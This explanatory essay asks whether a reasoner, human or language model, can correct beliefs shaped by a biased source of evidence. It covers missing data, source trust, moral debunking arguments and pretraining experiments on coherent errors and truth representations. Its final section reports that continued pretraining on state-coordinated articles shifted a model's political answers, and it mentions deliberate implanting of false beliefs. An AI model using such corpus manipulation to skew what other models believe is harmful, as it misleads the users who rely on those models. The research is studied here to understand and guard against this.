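A reasoner who doesn't know the selection rule can at least work out which conclusions hold under every possible rule. Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem. Data are missing at random if an outcome's value has no bearing on whether it is missing, and missing not at random otherwise. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, give the example of product reviews, which people with extreme opinions are more likely to write.

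Manski's approach is to assume nothing about the missing cases. Suppose a reader learns that journals printed only half of all completed studies, and 90% of those were favourable. The printed favourable studies then make up 45% of the total. If none of the unprinted studies was favourable, the true share is 45%, and if all of them were, it is 95%. In general,

P(seen) × P(favourable | seen) ≤ θ ≤ P(seen) × P(favourable | seen) + P(missing)

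The width of this range equals the share of studies that are missing. Reading more of the printed studies doesn't narrow it, but finding some of the missing ones does. The range from 45% to 95% includes both the 90% that the trusting reader favoured and the 50% that the audit found.

Assuming that the data are missing at random would reduce the range to a single figure, 90%. But Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, points out that no observation could refute this assumption, because it concerns cases that nobody observed. The data can refute some claims about the whole population. For example, the share of all studies that are favourable can't be only 40%, since the favourable printed ones alone make up 45%. In general, stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

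The usual complaint about such ranges is that they are too wide. Jiang and Ding (2018), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, say that they are often uninformative and need extra information to narrow them. But Manski argues that researchers should report a wide range if it is all that the evidence and credible assumptions support. For a large corpus, the range is usually even wider than in the example, because nobody knows what share of the facts went unreported. Without that share, the range for θ runs almost from zero to one.

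Chen and colleagues show how much extra information can help. If 40% of customers rate a service from 1 to 5 stars and their average is 4.2, the average for all customers could be anywhere from 2.28 to 4.68. The company may also have transcripts of every customer's conversation with its staff, including those who left no rating. A language model can score satisfaction from each transcript. The scores don't have to be accurate, because an analyst can check how they relate to real ratings among the customers who left one. If the same relation holds for the other customers, their scores limit what their ratings could have been. In experiments based on real customer-service dialogues, this made the ranges about 89% narrower.

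The method assumes that, among customers with the same true opinion, the model's score is unrelated to whether they left a rating. It also requires transcripts from customers who left no rating. The model makes these transcripts usable as evidence, but it would help little if the company had kept records only for customers who left ratings.

### Learning whom to trust

People seldom have an audit, so they try to learn from experience which sources are reliable. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model someone who uses Bayes' rule to do this over many news topics, without ever finding out the truth about any of them. She compares each source's reports with her own reasoning and direct experience, which she knows are imprecise but assumes are unbiased.

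A source's accuracy is the correlation between its reports and the truth. Its bias is the correlation between its reports and a partisan position that has, in fact, no connection with the truth. The yardstick has an accuracy and a bias of its own. In the long run, the person's trust in a source, meaning the accuracy she attributes to it, becomes

trust = source's accuracy + (yardstick's bias × source's bias) / yardstick's accuracy

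If the yardstick is unbiased, the last term disappears and she learns every source's accuracy correctly. This holds even if the yardstick is very imprecise, because its random errors average out over enough topics. A weak check can therefore identify strong sources, provided its errors are independent of theirs.

Now suppose the yardstick has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 gets a trust of 0.6, which correctly matches its accuracy. A partisan source that leans the same way she does, with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7, gets 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.7)/0.2, or 0.65. She therefore trusts the partisan source more, although it is half as accurate. A person with the opposite bias would give the same source a trust of −0.05.

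The small bias has a large effect because her own reasoning is a weak test of a source. Even a perfect source would have a correlation of only 0.2 with her reasoning, so she has to give small differences a lot of weight. The correlation is 0.12 for the neutral source and 0.13 for the partisan one.

More topics would make her more certain of these figures without correcting them. A wider range of sources may not help either. Gentzkow and colleagues find that seeing all the sources at once sometimes reduces the disagreement between people with opposite biases, but may also leave it unchanged or make it worse. The result holds even if people allow that their reasoning may be slightly biased.

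Gentzkow and colleagues show that a person who trusts nothing in advance never learns which sources to believe, because she can't rule out that any given source is perfectly accurate, worthless, or reliably the opposite of the truth. She has to start with some yardstick, which could be a particular source she trusted from the beginning, and any bias in it carries over to her judgements of everything else. A language model that judges a new document by how well it fits what the model learned in pretraining would be in a similar position, since its yardstick would come from the corpus.

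### Clues inside the corpus

A selection rule may still leave traces in the evidence, most obviously contradictions. If two statements can't both be true, at least one is false, although the conflict alone does not show which. Contradictions are least useful for detecting errors that are consistent with each other, because such errors produce few conflicts.

A reasoner can also resolve a contradiction the wrong way. Suppose the person in Gentzkow and colleagues' model has a yardstick with an accuracy of 0.1 and a bias of 0.2, and a purely partisan source correlates with it at 0.2. If she knows the yardstick's accuracy is 0.1, the correlation proves that something in her assumptions is wrong, because under them even a perfect source would reach only 0.1. But if she is unsure of its accuracy, she can explain the correlation by concluding that the yardstick is at least twice as accurate as it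 is. Gentzkow and colleagues describe this as a way Bayesian learning can produce overconfidence.

Evidence can also be so uniform that it undermines the assumption that made it count as evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence of a programme, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, it is more likely that their instruments are faulty or are responding to something in the local geology.

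A reader can apply the same idea to the literature that is 90% favourable. Small studies often miss real effects. If studies of this size would detect the effect only 60% of the time, even if the treatment works as well as its advocates believe, then at most about 60% of all studies run should be favourable. Since favourable studies outnumber unfavourable ones 9 to 1 in print, journals must be at least six times as likely to print a favourable study as an unfavourable one. The papers list the study sizes, so this clue comes largely from inside the literature, but the reader also needs some knowledge of how studies work.

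Numerical results contain more clues than a count of favourable verdicts. If journals print only statistically significant estimates, the published estimates will have a gap around zero, and a reader who expects unselected estimates to be spread smoothly can see that something has removed the insignificant ones. This is how an open-minded reader of a biased literature might learn the publication rule. Andrews and Kasy have a second method that uses collections of published studies without replications. It also assumes that precise and imprecise studies investigate effects of similar size. If the imprecise ones report larger effects, selection is the likely reason.

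Sources with opposed interests are useful because they should skew the data in opposite directions. Suppose a journal sponsored by a treatment's manufacturer prints favourable and unfavourable studies at odds of 9 to 1, and one sponsored by a competitor prints them at 1 to 1. If the manufacturer's journal is no more likely to print an unfavourable study than a favourable one, and the competitor's is no more likely to print a favourable study than an unfavourable one, then between 50% and 90% of all studies are favourable. If the two journals also select equally strongly, the true odds are the geometric mean, 3 to 1, or 75% favourable.

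The journals differ, so at least one of them is selecting what it publishes. Agreement wouldn't rule out selection, because rivals can neglect the same facts, as the opposed news outlets did with heart disease. The range between them could then be narrow and still not contain the truth.

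## Can a mind check its starting points with tools they shaped?

The reader of a biased literature could make progress when she had information from outside the journals, such as an auditor's list or some knowledge of how often small studies miss real effects. But everything she would use to judge the journals, including her idea of a good study, might have come from the journals themselves. Philosophers have examined this problem most closely in ethics, where there is no agreed outside record to compare people's values with.

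### Contaminated tools

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes.

The argument starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everywhere, people judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness with kindness. Creatures that made the opposite judgements would have left few descendants. Selection influenced these judgements indirectly, by shaping basic feelings that something is called for, which then shaped the judgements people put into words. Street suggests that if humans had evolved more as lions did, males would often have felt that they ought to kill another male's young, and human ethics would have differed accordingly.

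Suppose this process had no connection with the truth about value. Street compares that to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course. The boat might get there, but only by luck. So many value judgements are possible that, without a remarkable coincidence, most of ours would be wrong.

A realist may reply that reflection can correct our values, since people have reflected on them for thousands of years and have rejected many. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but denies that it provides an independent check on them. To assess one value judgement, a person has to hold others fixed, at least for the moment, and the same cause shaped those too. Reflection therefore tests judgements that are mostly wrong against others that are mostly wrong.

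Street thinks the conclusion that most of our values are wrong is so implausible that realists must abandon one of the assumptions behind it. They could say that selection favoured ancestors who recognized true values, but Street thinks biology has a simpler explanation: parents who felt that they should look after their children had more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was correct. Street takes the remaining option, which is to give up realism and hold that values ultimately depend on what people value.

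Contaminated materials do not necessarily mean contaminated tools. Even if most of a person's judgements are wrong, the ones she reasons with might be among the few that are right. But she would need a way to identify them, and the obvious candidate is to check which judgements fit together.

### Beliefs that fit together

Moral philosophers already have a method of this kind, called reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in 1971. A person begins with judgements about right and wrong that she made calmly, with good information and nothing to gain. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until the principles and judgements agree.

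The objection that reflective equilibrium can't improve a bad set of starting beliefs is older than Street's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Richard Brandt's 1979 complaint that nobody had given a reason to think a person's confidence in a moral belief shows how credible it is. The finished system could be a coherent fiction. Someone who started out convinced that killing at random is a duty might also reach an equilibrium by adjusting her other beliefs to fit.

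How much a consistency check can correct depends on the pattern of the errors. A navigator might have a chart of five islands and a logbook that correctly records the distance and direction between each pair. If the chart-maker drew every island ten miles too far east, the chart still agrees with the logbook on every pair, so the navigator's beliefs are consistent even though every position on the chart is wrong.

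Suppose instead that only one island is out of place. The four pairs that include it conflict with the logbook, and the other six agree. The navigator moves that island until all ten pairs agree, and the chart is now correct. Because the error conflicted with the logbook, the navigator could remove it without any new observation.

But the same conflicts would appear if the chart placed four islands ten miles too far east and the fifth correctly. The six pairs among the four would agree with the logbook, and the four pairs that include the fifth would not. This is a small case of the identification problem. A navigator who makes the fewest changes will move the only correctly placed island, which makes the chart consistent but leaves all five islands ten miles too far east.

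A single independent check is enough to tell the cases apart. If the navigator uses the stars to find one island's true position, the logbook gives the positions of the other four. The navigator can't find that first position through consistency alone, but can then use consistency to correct the rest of the chart.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer Brandt by pointing to its wider form, in which a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and theories from psychology and other sciences. Norman Daniels adds that these background theories must rest on different judgements from those that support the moral principles, so that no judgement is counted twice. This requirement prevents obvious circularity, but different judgements can still share a cause, as the errors in the positions of four islands did.

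Baumberger and Brun go further and require that enough of the final commitments have some credibility independent of their coherence. This seems to concede Brandt's main point. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, prefer to assess distorted commitments during the process instead of filtering them out beforehand. This avoids having to decide in advance which commitments are distorted, but it works only if something in the process exposes the distortion.

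Some evidence suggests that a mind may not be able to check its starting points by reflection alone. In a 2015 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A philosopher who has read the study can allow for the effect in her own judgements, but she learned about it from an experiment rather than by reflection.

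### Learning where a belief came from

People more often discover that something irrelevant has influenced one particular belief. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic statements, whose truth depends on the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when a discovery like this should make someone less confident. The answer can't be "always", because irrelevant factors have influenced every belief.

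In one of Vavova's examples, a volunteer watches a short video, reads some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and becomes convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell her that subliminal cues in the video primed half the volunteers to read the data in a particular way, and that the priming worked on everyone in that half. They won't say who was in which half. The volunteer can't reassure herself by reasoning that the therapy works, that she believes it does, and that she must therefore have been lucky. That argument relies on her reading of the data, which is now in doubt.

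She can still make a sensible estimate without rereading the data. Suppose that half of the unprimed volunteers also found the data convincing, and that unprimed people who are convinced by such data are right 90% of the time. Since she was convinced, the chance that she is in the primed half is two in three. If she is, her conviction is not evidence either way, and she should go back to her starting point, say 50%. Weighting the two possibilities by their chances gives a confidence of about 63%.

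David Christensen's independence principle is a general form of this idea. He argues that when someone disagrees with me, I should not rely on the reasoning behind my own opinion to assess whether theirs should change it. In his best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither can conclude that the other made the mistake just because her own calculation gave a different answer, so both should become much less confident in their answers.

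Ronald Dworkin thought that such discoveries about oneself should change nothing. If a person had good reasons for a belief, she still has them, and she can consider herself lucky that her upbringing led her to the right view. Vavova answers that this reasoning would let someone ignore even learning that she had been hypnotized into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine.

Philosophers who accept some independence requirement must still decide how strong it should be. On a demanding version, a person must lose confidence in a belief unless she has independent reason to think she is reliable about such matters. Roger White objects that this leads to a very general skepticism. For example, we have no independent way to answer whether all our experience is an illusion. White concludes that we must sometimes be entitled to endorse our own reasoning from within.

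Vavova thinks that White, and Adam Elga in an unpublished paper, considered only demanding principles of this kind. A more modest one requires a person to revise a belief only when she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Cohen probably had such a reason, because he regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy, yet the students of at least one were mistaken. His case would have been different if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was unusually charismatic and Oxford's was a bore, because he could then have suspected that it was the Harvard students who had been unduly influenced.

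The modest principle lets people keep most of their beliefs, but for the same reason it does little to correct a thorough distortion. The navigator who places every island ten miles too far east has no sign of error, so the principle doesn't require any change.

### When everything is in question

A person who sets aside all her beliefs has nothing left to use in judging whether she is mistaken. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova uses this point to pose a dilemma for evolutionary arguments against moral knowledge. To conclude that evolution has misled us about morality, we have to think that the true moral beliefs differ from the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce. That requires some idea of which moral beliefs are true.

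If we may assume, for example, that pain is bad and survival is good, we can see that evolution inclined us towards some true moral beliefs, which we can keep and use to correct others. If we may assume nothing about morality, we can't tell whether evolution pushed us towards the truth or away from it, so we have no evidence that our moral beliefs are wrong.

Suppose someone who knows nothing about US politics tries to identify the nineteenth president by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. She can work out that she has only about a 2% chance of being right, which might seem to show that we can recognize a worthless method without knowing any of the right answers. Vavova replies that the person drawing does know something relevant, namely that the draw has no connection with who was president. In the moral case, the skeptic still has to prove that there is no connection.

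Vavova claims to have shown only that the evolutionary argument gives us no reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken, not that they are accurate. This is a serious limitation if the goal is to correct errors. The lion-like people in Street's example could reason in the same way. They would observe that evolution inclined them to approve of killing rivals' young, assume that such killing is right, and conclude that evolution had given them accurate moral beliefs. If there is an independent truth about the matter, they and we can't both be correct. The dilemma may show that each group can reasonably keep its starting points, but it doesn't show that reflecting on them will bring either group closer to the truth.

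### Rebuilding a ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who criticize their beliefs without setting them all aside to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it into dock. When they remove a beam, they must replace it immediately, and the rest of the ship supports them while they work. They might eventually replace every beam, but never all of them together.

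Neurath's ship shows how we can question one belief without first justifying all the others. It also shows how a belief can serve as a standard today and be examined tomorrow, but Street already allows for this by saying that reflection holds some judgements fixed only for the time being. If most of the beams are sound, the sailors can stand on them while they replace the rotten ones, but if every beam has the same rot and the sailors cut new beams from the old, the order of repairs makes no difference. In a 1921 version of the image, Neurath also gives them driftwood, which comes from outside the ship.

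McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, gives a similar example in which a scientist discovers that a batch of data is inaccurate and an assistant suggests reflecting on it carefully. Reflection won't turn bad data into good data. The scientist might still learn something from the batch by using empirical knowledge from other sources, but McKay argues that ethics has no such outside source, because all moral thinking ultimately depends on the same evolved intuitions.

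### What has to escape

William FitzPatrick thinks moral reflection can become independent of its evolutionary origins. With training, people learn to recognize what makes an act wrong, such as its cruelty or injustice, and believe it is wrong because they have recognized this. Training takes mathematicians far beyond anything evolution prepared them for, and he sees no reason ethics should be different.

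McKay replies that nobody can begin to reflect on whether an act is wrong without some prior notion of what makes acts wrong, and that evolution shaped this notion. People can use mature moral views to revise their early intuitions, which gives them some distance from their starting points, but those views depend on the same intuitions. Mathematics and science are in a better position because they had better starting points. Ancestors who misjudged quantities or causes tended to die sooner, so selection favoured roughly accurate beliefs about them. Street makes the same exception for beliefs about cliffs and predators, since the best explanation of why those beliefs were useful is that the cliffs and predators were there.

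The argument is therefore compatible with much successful reasoning. It applies where a cause unconnected with the truth shaped everything the reasoner has to work with, and whether it applies in a particular case depends on the history of her beliefs. Even in ethics, the argument is disputable. Russ Shafer-Landau proposes looking for moral beliefs that natural selection is unlikely to have produced, such as the belief that all people have equal moral worth, and using them as a new foundation.

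McKay objects that something else must have produced those beliefs, and that neither chance nor competition between cultures is likely to have favoured true ones. Whether or not McKay is right about ethics, the objection points to a second requirement for correcting distorted beliefs. A person needs some belief or method that escaped the distortion, and it must also have some connection with the truth. A second chart drawn by guesswork would be free of the first chart-maker's error but of no use to the navigator. The star sighting is useful because it depends on the island's real position and the chart-maker had no influence on it.

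## Does learning to predict text filter out falsehood?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its corpus and gives it no independent check on whether the corpus is true. Even so, a model can be more accurate than any of the people who wrote its training text, as long as those people made different mistakes.

### A vote among the sources

Suppose 100 sources answer the same question and 20 of them are right. The other 80 are spread evenly over nine wrong answers, so about nine sources give each wrong answer. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 20%. It is right one time in five, like the average source, if it draws its answer at random from these probabilities, but it is right every time if it always gives the most probable answer.

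If 30 of the 80 mistaken sources agree on one wrong answer, that answer leads the right one by 30 to 20, and a model that always gives the most probable answer is always wrong. The rule that removed the random errors then makes the model less accurate than its sources.

A setting called temperature gives a range of options between these two ways of answering. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the first example, the right answer's chance is 20% at a temperature of 1, 36% at 0.5 and 74% at 0.25. In the second example, a temperature of 0.25 raises the leading error's chance from 30% to 82%.

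Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that when a model's sources all answer the same questions and contribute equally, the model needs a low temperature to outperform the best of them. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained model gives each answer as often as the sources do on average, so its expected score is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best one. A low temperature makes the model favor the answer with the most support across the sources.

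They tested this on chess, using models with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers, including weights) that learned from written records of human games, without seeing a board or the rules. Each model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of around 1500. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, a vote removes many of their mistakes.

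The third model did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less, and they suggest this is why. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Presumably players rated 1500 tend to lack the same skills, so a vote among them can't supply those skills. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert.

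### Sources that know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the vote "denoising" and describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources. In selection, the model takes each answer from the sources that know the subject. In generalization, it combines facts from several sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

To test all three, they replaced the names in a network of real facts from the public database Wikidata with fictional ones, so that a model could not already know the answers. They simulated sources that each got some facts right and others wrong, and trained models on paragraphs that these sources generated. In the denoising test, each source was right about only 20% of the facts and made its errors independently of the others. A model trained on 100 such sources answered more than 80% of questions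 correctly at a temperature of 0, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1.

Selection requires sources to write more about what they know. For two sources, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues derive the condition

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

Here r is how well a source answers a question, and g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that source. The average is over all test questions. The model can outperform both sources only if the source that answers a question better also tends to write more about it.

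In their experiment, a source with accuracy *s* on a topic wrote down each fact with probability α*s* + (1 − α). If α is 0.8, a source that knows everything about a topic writes down every fact, and one that knows nothing still writes down one in five. Suppose that 5 of 100 sources know the topic perfectly and the other 95 know nothing. Each fact then gets 5 correct mentions and about 19 wrong ones. The correct answer is the most common if the wrong answers differ widely, but it is outnumbered 19 to 5 if the ignorant sources share a misconception. If α is 1, the ignorant sources write nothing, so every mention is correct.

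With enough sources and α close to 1, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each source knew only 1% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. But their simulation appears to have drawn wrong facts at random here too, so it tests shared misconceptions less well than it tests errors that vary from source to source.

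Generalization was harder. One source might know which town a person comes from, and another which country the town is in. A model with a billion parameters named the person's country correctly 34% of the time, against 20% for a guess based on the most common answers. When it wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues explain that this splits the question into two facts, each of which some source knew. Writing out reasoning therefore recovered conclusions that no source had stated. But the sources never wrote anything false, so the test doesn't show what happens when a model combines a true fact with a false one.

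### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

A vote picks the right answer only if that answer is more common than any particular wrong one. To test whether learning to predict text gives right answers any advantage beyond their frequency, Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one right and one wrong solution.

In one corpus the errors were random. One solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11, and the next would contain an unrelated mistake. In the other corpus the errors were coherent, because every solution to a given type of problem applied the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

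Researchers usually test such a model by checking whether it gives the right solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Krestnikov points out that this is unfair when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model divides its probability equally between right and wrong, and there are ten possible wrong solutions. The right solution gets 50% and each wrong one gets 5%, so the right one wins every comparison although the model has no preference for correctness. Krestnikov therefore measured

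share = P(right) / [P(right) + sum of P(wrong)]

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced. The baseline for a model that only reproduces its corpus is still exactly 50%.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against coherent errors | Coherent errors, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
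| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave 59.0% of the probability to right solutions, a real but modest preference. The same model scored 87.4% on the usual pairwise test. Small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training, which lowers the share for right ones, so the smaller models' low figures don't show that they preferred errors. In a similar test on an error-free corpus, where the ideal score was 100%, the smallest model scored 64.1% and the largest 99.7%.

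When the errors were coherent, no model tended to assign the correct solution a higher probability than the false one. The scores fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Larger models did no better. Between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, scores stayed within 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against coherent ones.

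Changing the proportions sharpened the contrast between coherent and random errors. The smallest model preferred a coherent error in 72% of comparisons when that error made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it made up 80%. With four random errors for every right solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the right one 36% of the probability, well above the neutral figure of 20%.

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which language models repeated falsehoods common among people. In Krestnikov's controlled experiments with coherent errors, the model didn't reject the falsehood even when it was no more common than the truth.

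### The compression explanation

Krestnikov originally explained the difference through compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, so learning to predict is related to finding short descriptions of the text. A few rules describe all the correct solutions, whereas a model has to memorize random errors one by one. If training favours short descriptions, it should favour the truth over random errors, but not over a false rule that is as short as the true one.

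This fits the main results, but it also implies that a more complicated false system should do worse against the truth. Krestnikov tested this by using two false rules instead of one, with each problem's rule chosen at random. The result did not support the prediction, because the right solution's share of the probability hardly changed, at 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. The right solution won 79% of pairwise comparisons, up from 47%, only because the model split the same amount of probability between two errors.

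A second experiment used a single false rule that required the model to remember 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, the share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, again with no sign of an increase. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that these experiments demonstrate a compression mechanism, and now treats the idea only as motivation for the work.

How well a model can predict the error seems to matter more than how long the rule is. In another experiment, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which false answer appeared. Models could learn this pattern, and at 474 million parameters the right answer's share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the false answer was random. The right answer still beat the false answer that the pattern selected, by about 65 to 35, so the lower share does not show that the model favored the error. It may only mean that the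 model was less certain of its arithmetic.

The models did favor the truth over one coherent error. For the simplest false rule in the second experiment, which had a single number to remember, they gave correct solutions 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the remaining steps correct. Perhaps those steps helped to expose the error, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. In a related experiment, adding checks that connected a false rule to other kinds of problem raised the smallest model's pairwise score from about 47% to 71%. Krestnikov did not measure the share of probability given to correct solutions there, so the result is only a hint that links to other knowledge can help.

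The experiments used small models and mostly artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. The result for coherent errors also held for the Wikipedia paragraphs with consistently swapped names, where models preferred the original in only 46–49% of comparisons. A full-sized corpus contains far more true statements that could conflict with a false one, but learning to predict text doesn't guarantee that a model will use those conflicts.

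### True or merely plausible

A large corpus contains surprising truths as well as popular misconceptions, and a model trained on both could judge a claim by whether it is true or by whether it sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which criterion models use at many stages of pretraining. They used Olmo 3 and Apertus, whose developers publish copies saved during training.

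Each prompt listed obvious claims with labels, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (true) or that the Renaissance began in Japan (false). The model then had to label a less obvious claim, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, which sounds false but is true. The labels in the prompt fit both "true" and "sounds true", so the model's label for the last claim indicated which one it was using. This is a small case of the identification problem.

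Throughout pretraining, the models switched back and forth between plausibility and truth, sometimes abruptly, rather than moving steadily towards truth. A simpler test in the same study also showed sudden changes. The answers to a series of sums happened to run 1, 2, 3, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of writing 4. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

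Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable during these swings. Wen and colleagues suggest that deeper and shallower methods compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the latest training data may determine which the model uses. Larger models relied less on shallow patterns but were still unstable on harder tasks. A model may therefore distinguish true statements from merely plausible ones at one stage of pretraining and fail to do so soon afterwards.

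### What the model represents as true

Researchers have also looked inside models for a marker of truth. A model represents each statement it processes as long lists of numbers. In many models, a single flat boundary separates most of the lists for true statements from those for false ones, and the same boundary works across quite different subjects. If this boundary tracked truth itself, it might provide a check on the corpus.

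Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that such boundaries arise because false statements tend to occur together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. The labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so this is only indirect evidence about false claims.

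They then trained small models on artificial texts that each stated two facts, such as the capital of one country and the nationality of one person. With probability ρ both facts were correct, and otherwise a program filled in both at random. When there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of text it is reading saves a model

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of prediction error per text. This is one bit if half the texts are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are. The models first memorized the usual answer for each subject. Only later did they develop a boundary between true and false, by comparing the answer they remembered with the one in the text. When the two matched, they became more confident in their memory for the second fact.

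In this account, "true" means "agrees with the most frequent answer in training". If most of a corpus gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that worked this way would put Canberra on the false side of the boundary. The boundary could help a model detect an unreliable page, but not an error that most pages shared.

### Learning which sources to trust

Models can also learn during training to absorb more from some sources than from others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using questions about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. The training text also included definitions linking aliases to people. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters that marked its source. The first source's definitions always matched the answers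 elsewhere in the data, and the second source's never did.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases from both sources, but not on questions about them. When they asked the model about the new aliases, it relied more on the definitions from the first source. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the model must have learned it in the first stage. The effect was small but consistent. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

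The models did not ignore the unreliable source. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly whom an alias stood for, the models did better on definitions from a third source they had never seen before than on definitions from the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this.

In this experiment, the language model treated a source as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training data. Similarly, the person in Gentzkow and colleagues' model judges sources against a standard. If the standard is sound, learning which sources are reliable lets the language model learn more from them on subjects where it has no other information. But if most of a corpus repeats an error, the language model will treat a page that corrects the error as unreliable, and may learn less from that page's other statements too. The experiment didn't test this case, but the mechanism gives no reason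 to expect the language model to favor the correction over the error.

### State media in training data

Governments that control the press can make many sources repeat the same thing, and the resulting text is now in the corpora that developers use. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training corpus, for material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%. The second figure matters more for a vote among sources, because only texts on a subject count in the vote on it. If the other 76% disagree with one another, a coordinated 24% can be the largest group.

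Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on state-coordinated articles. Researchers use a similar method to implant false beliefs on purpose, but these articles were real. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave answers to political questions in Chinese that were, nearly 80% of the time, more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

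Commercial models show a pattern that fits this. In a blind comparison, nine annotators judged the Chinese answer to a question about China's leaders or institutions more favourable than the English one 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, the less free the press was, the more favourable models' answers about the government were in the local language relative to English. Good Authority, a political science site, reports the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These comparisons are correlational, and languages differ in more than the press of the countries where they are spoken. They also measure how favourable an answer is, not how accurate it is. The training experiment is stronger evidence that coordinated text changes a model's answers, but it used only one model and did not measure accuracy either.

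The supply of such text depends partly on which publishers let web crawlers in. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) identified 118 million state media articles in existing training corpora, counting both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among the English articles, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the most recent jump to independent publishers blocking crawlers. Over the same period, state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The larger change was in the independent broadcasters, which might have contradicted the controlled outlets but largely disappeared from the crawls.

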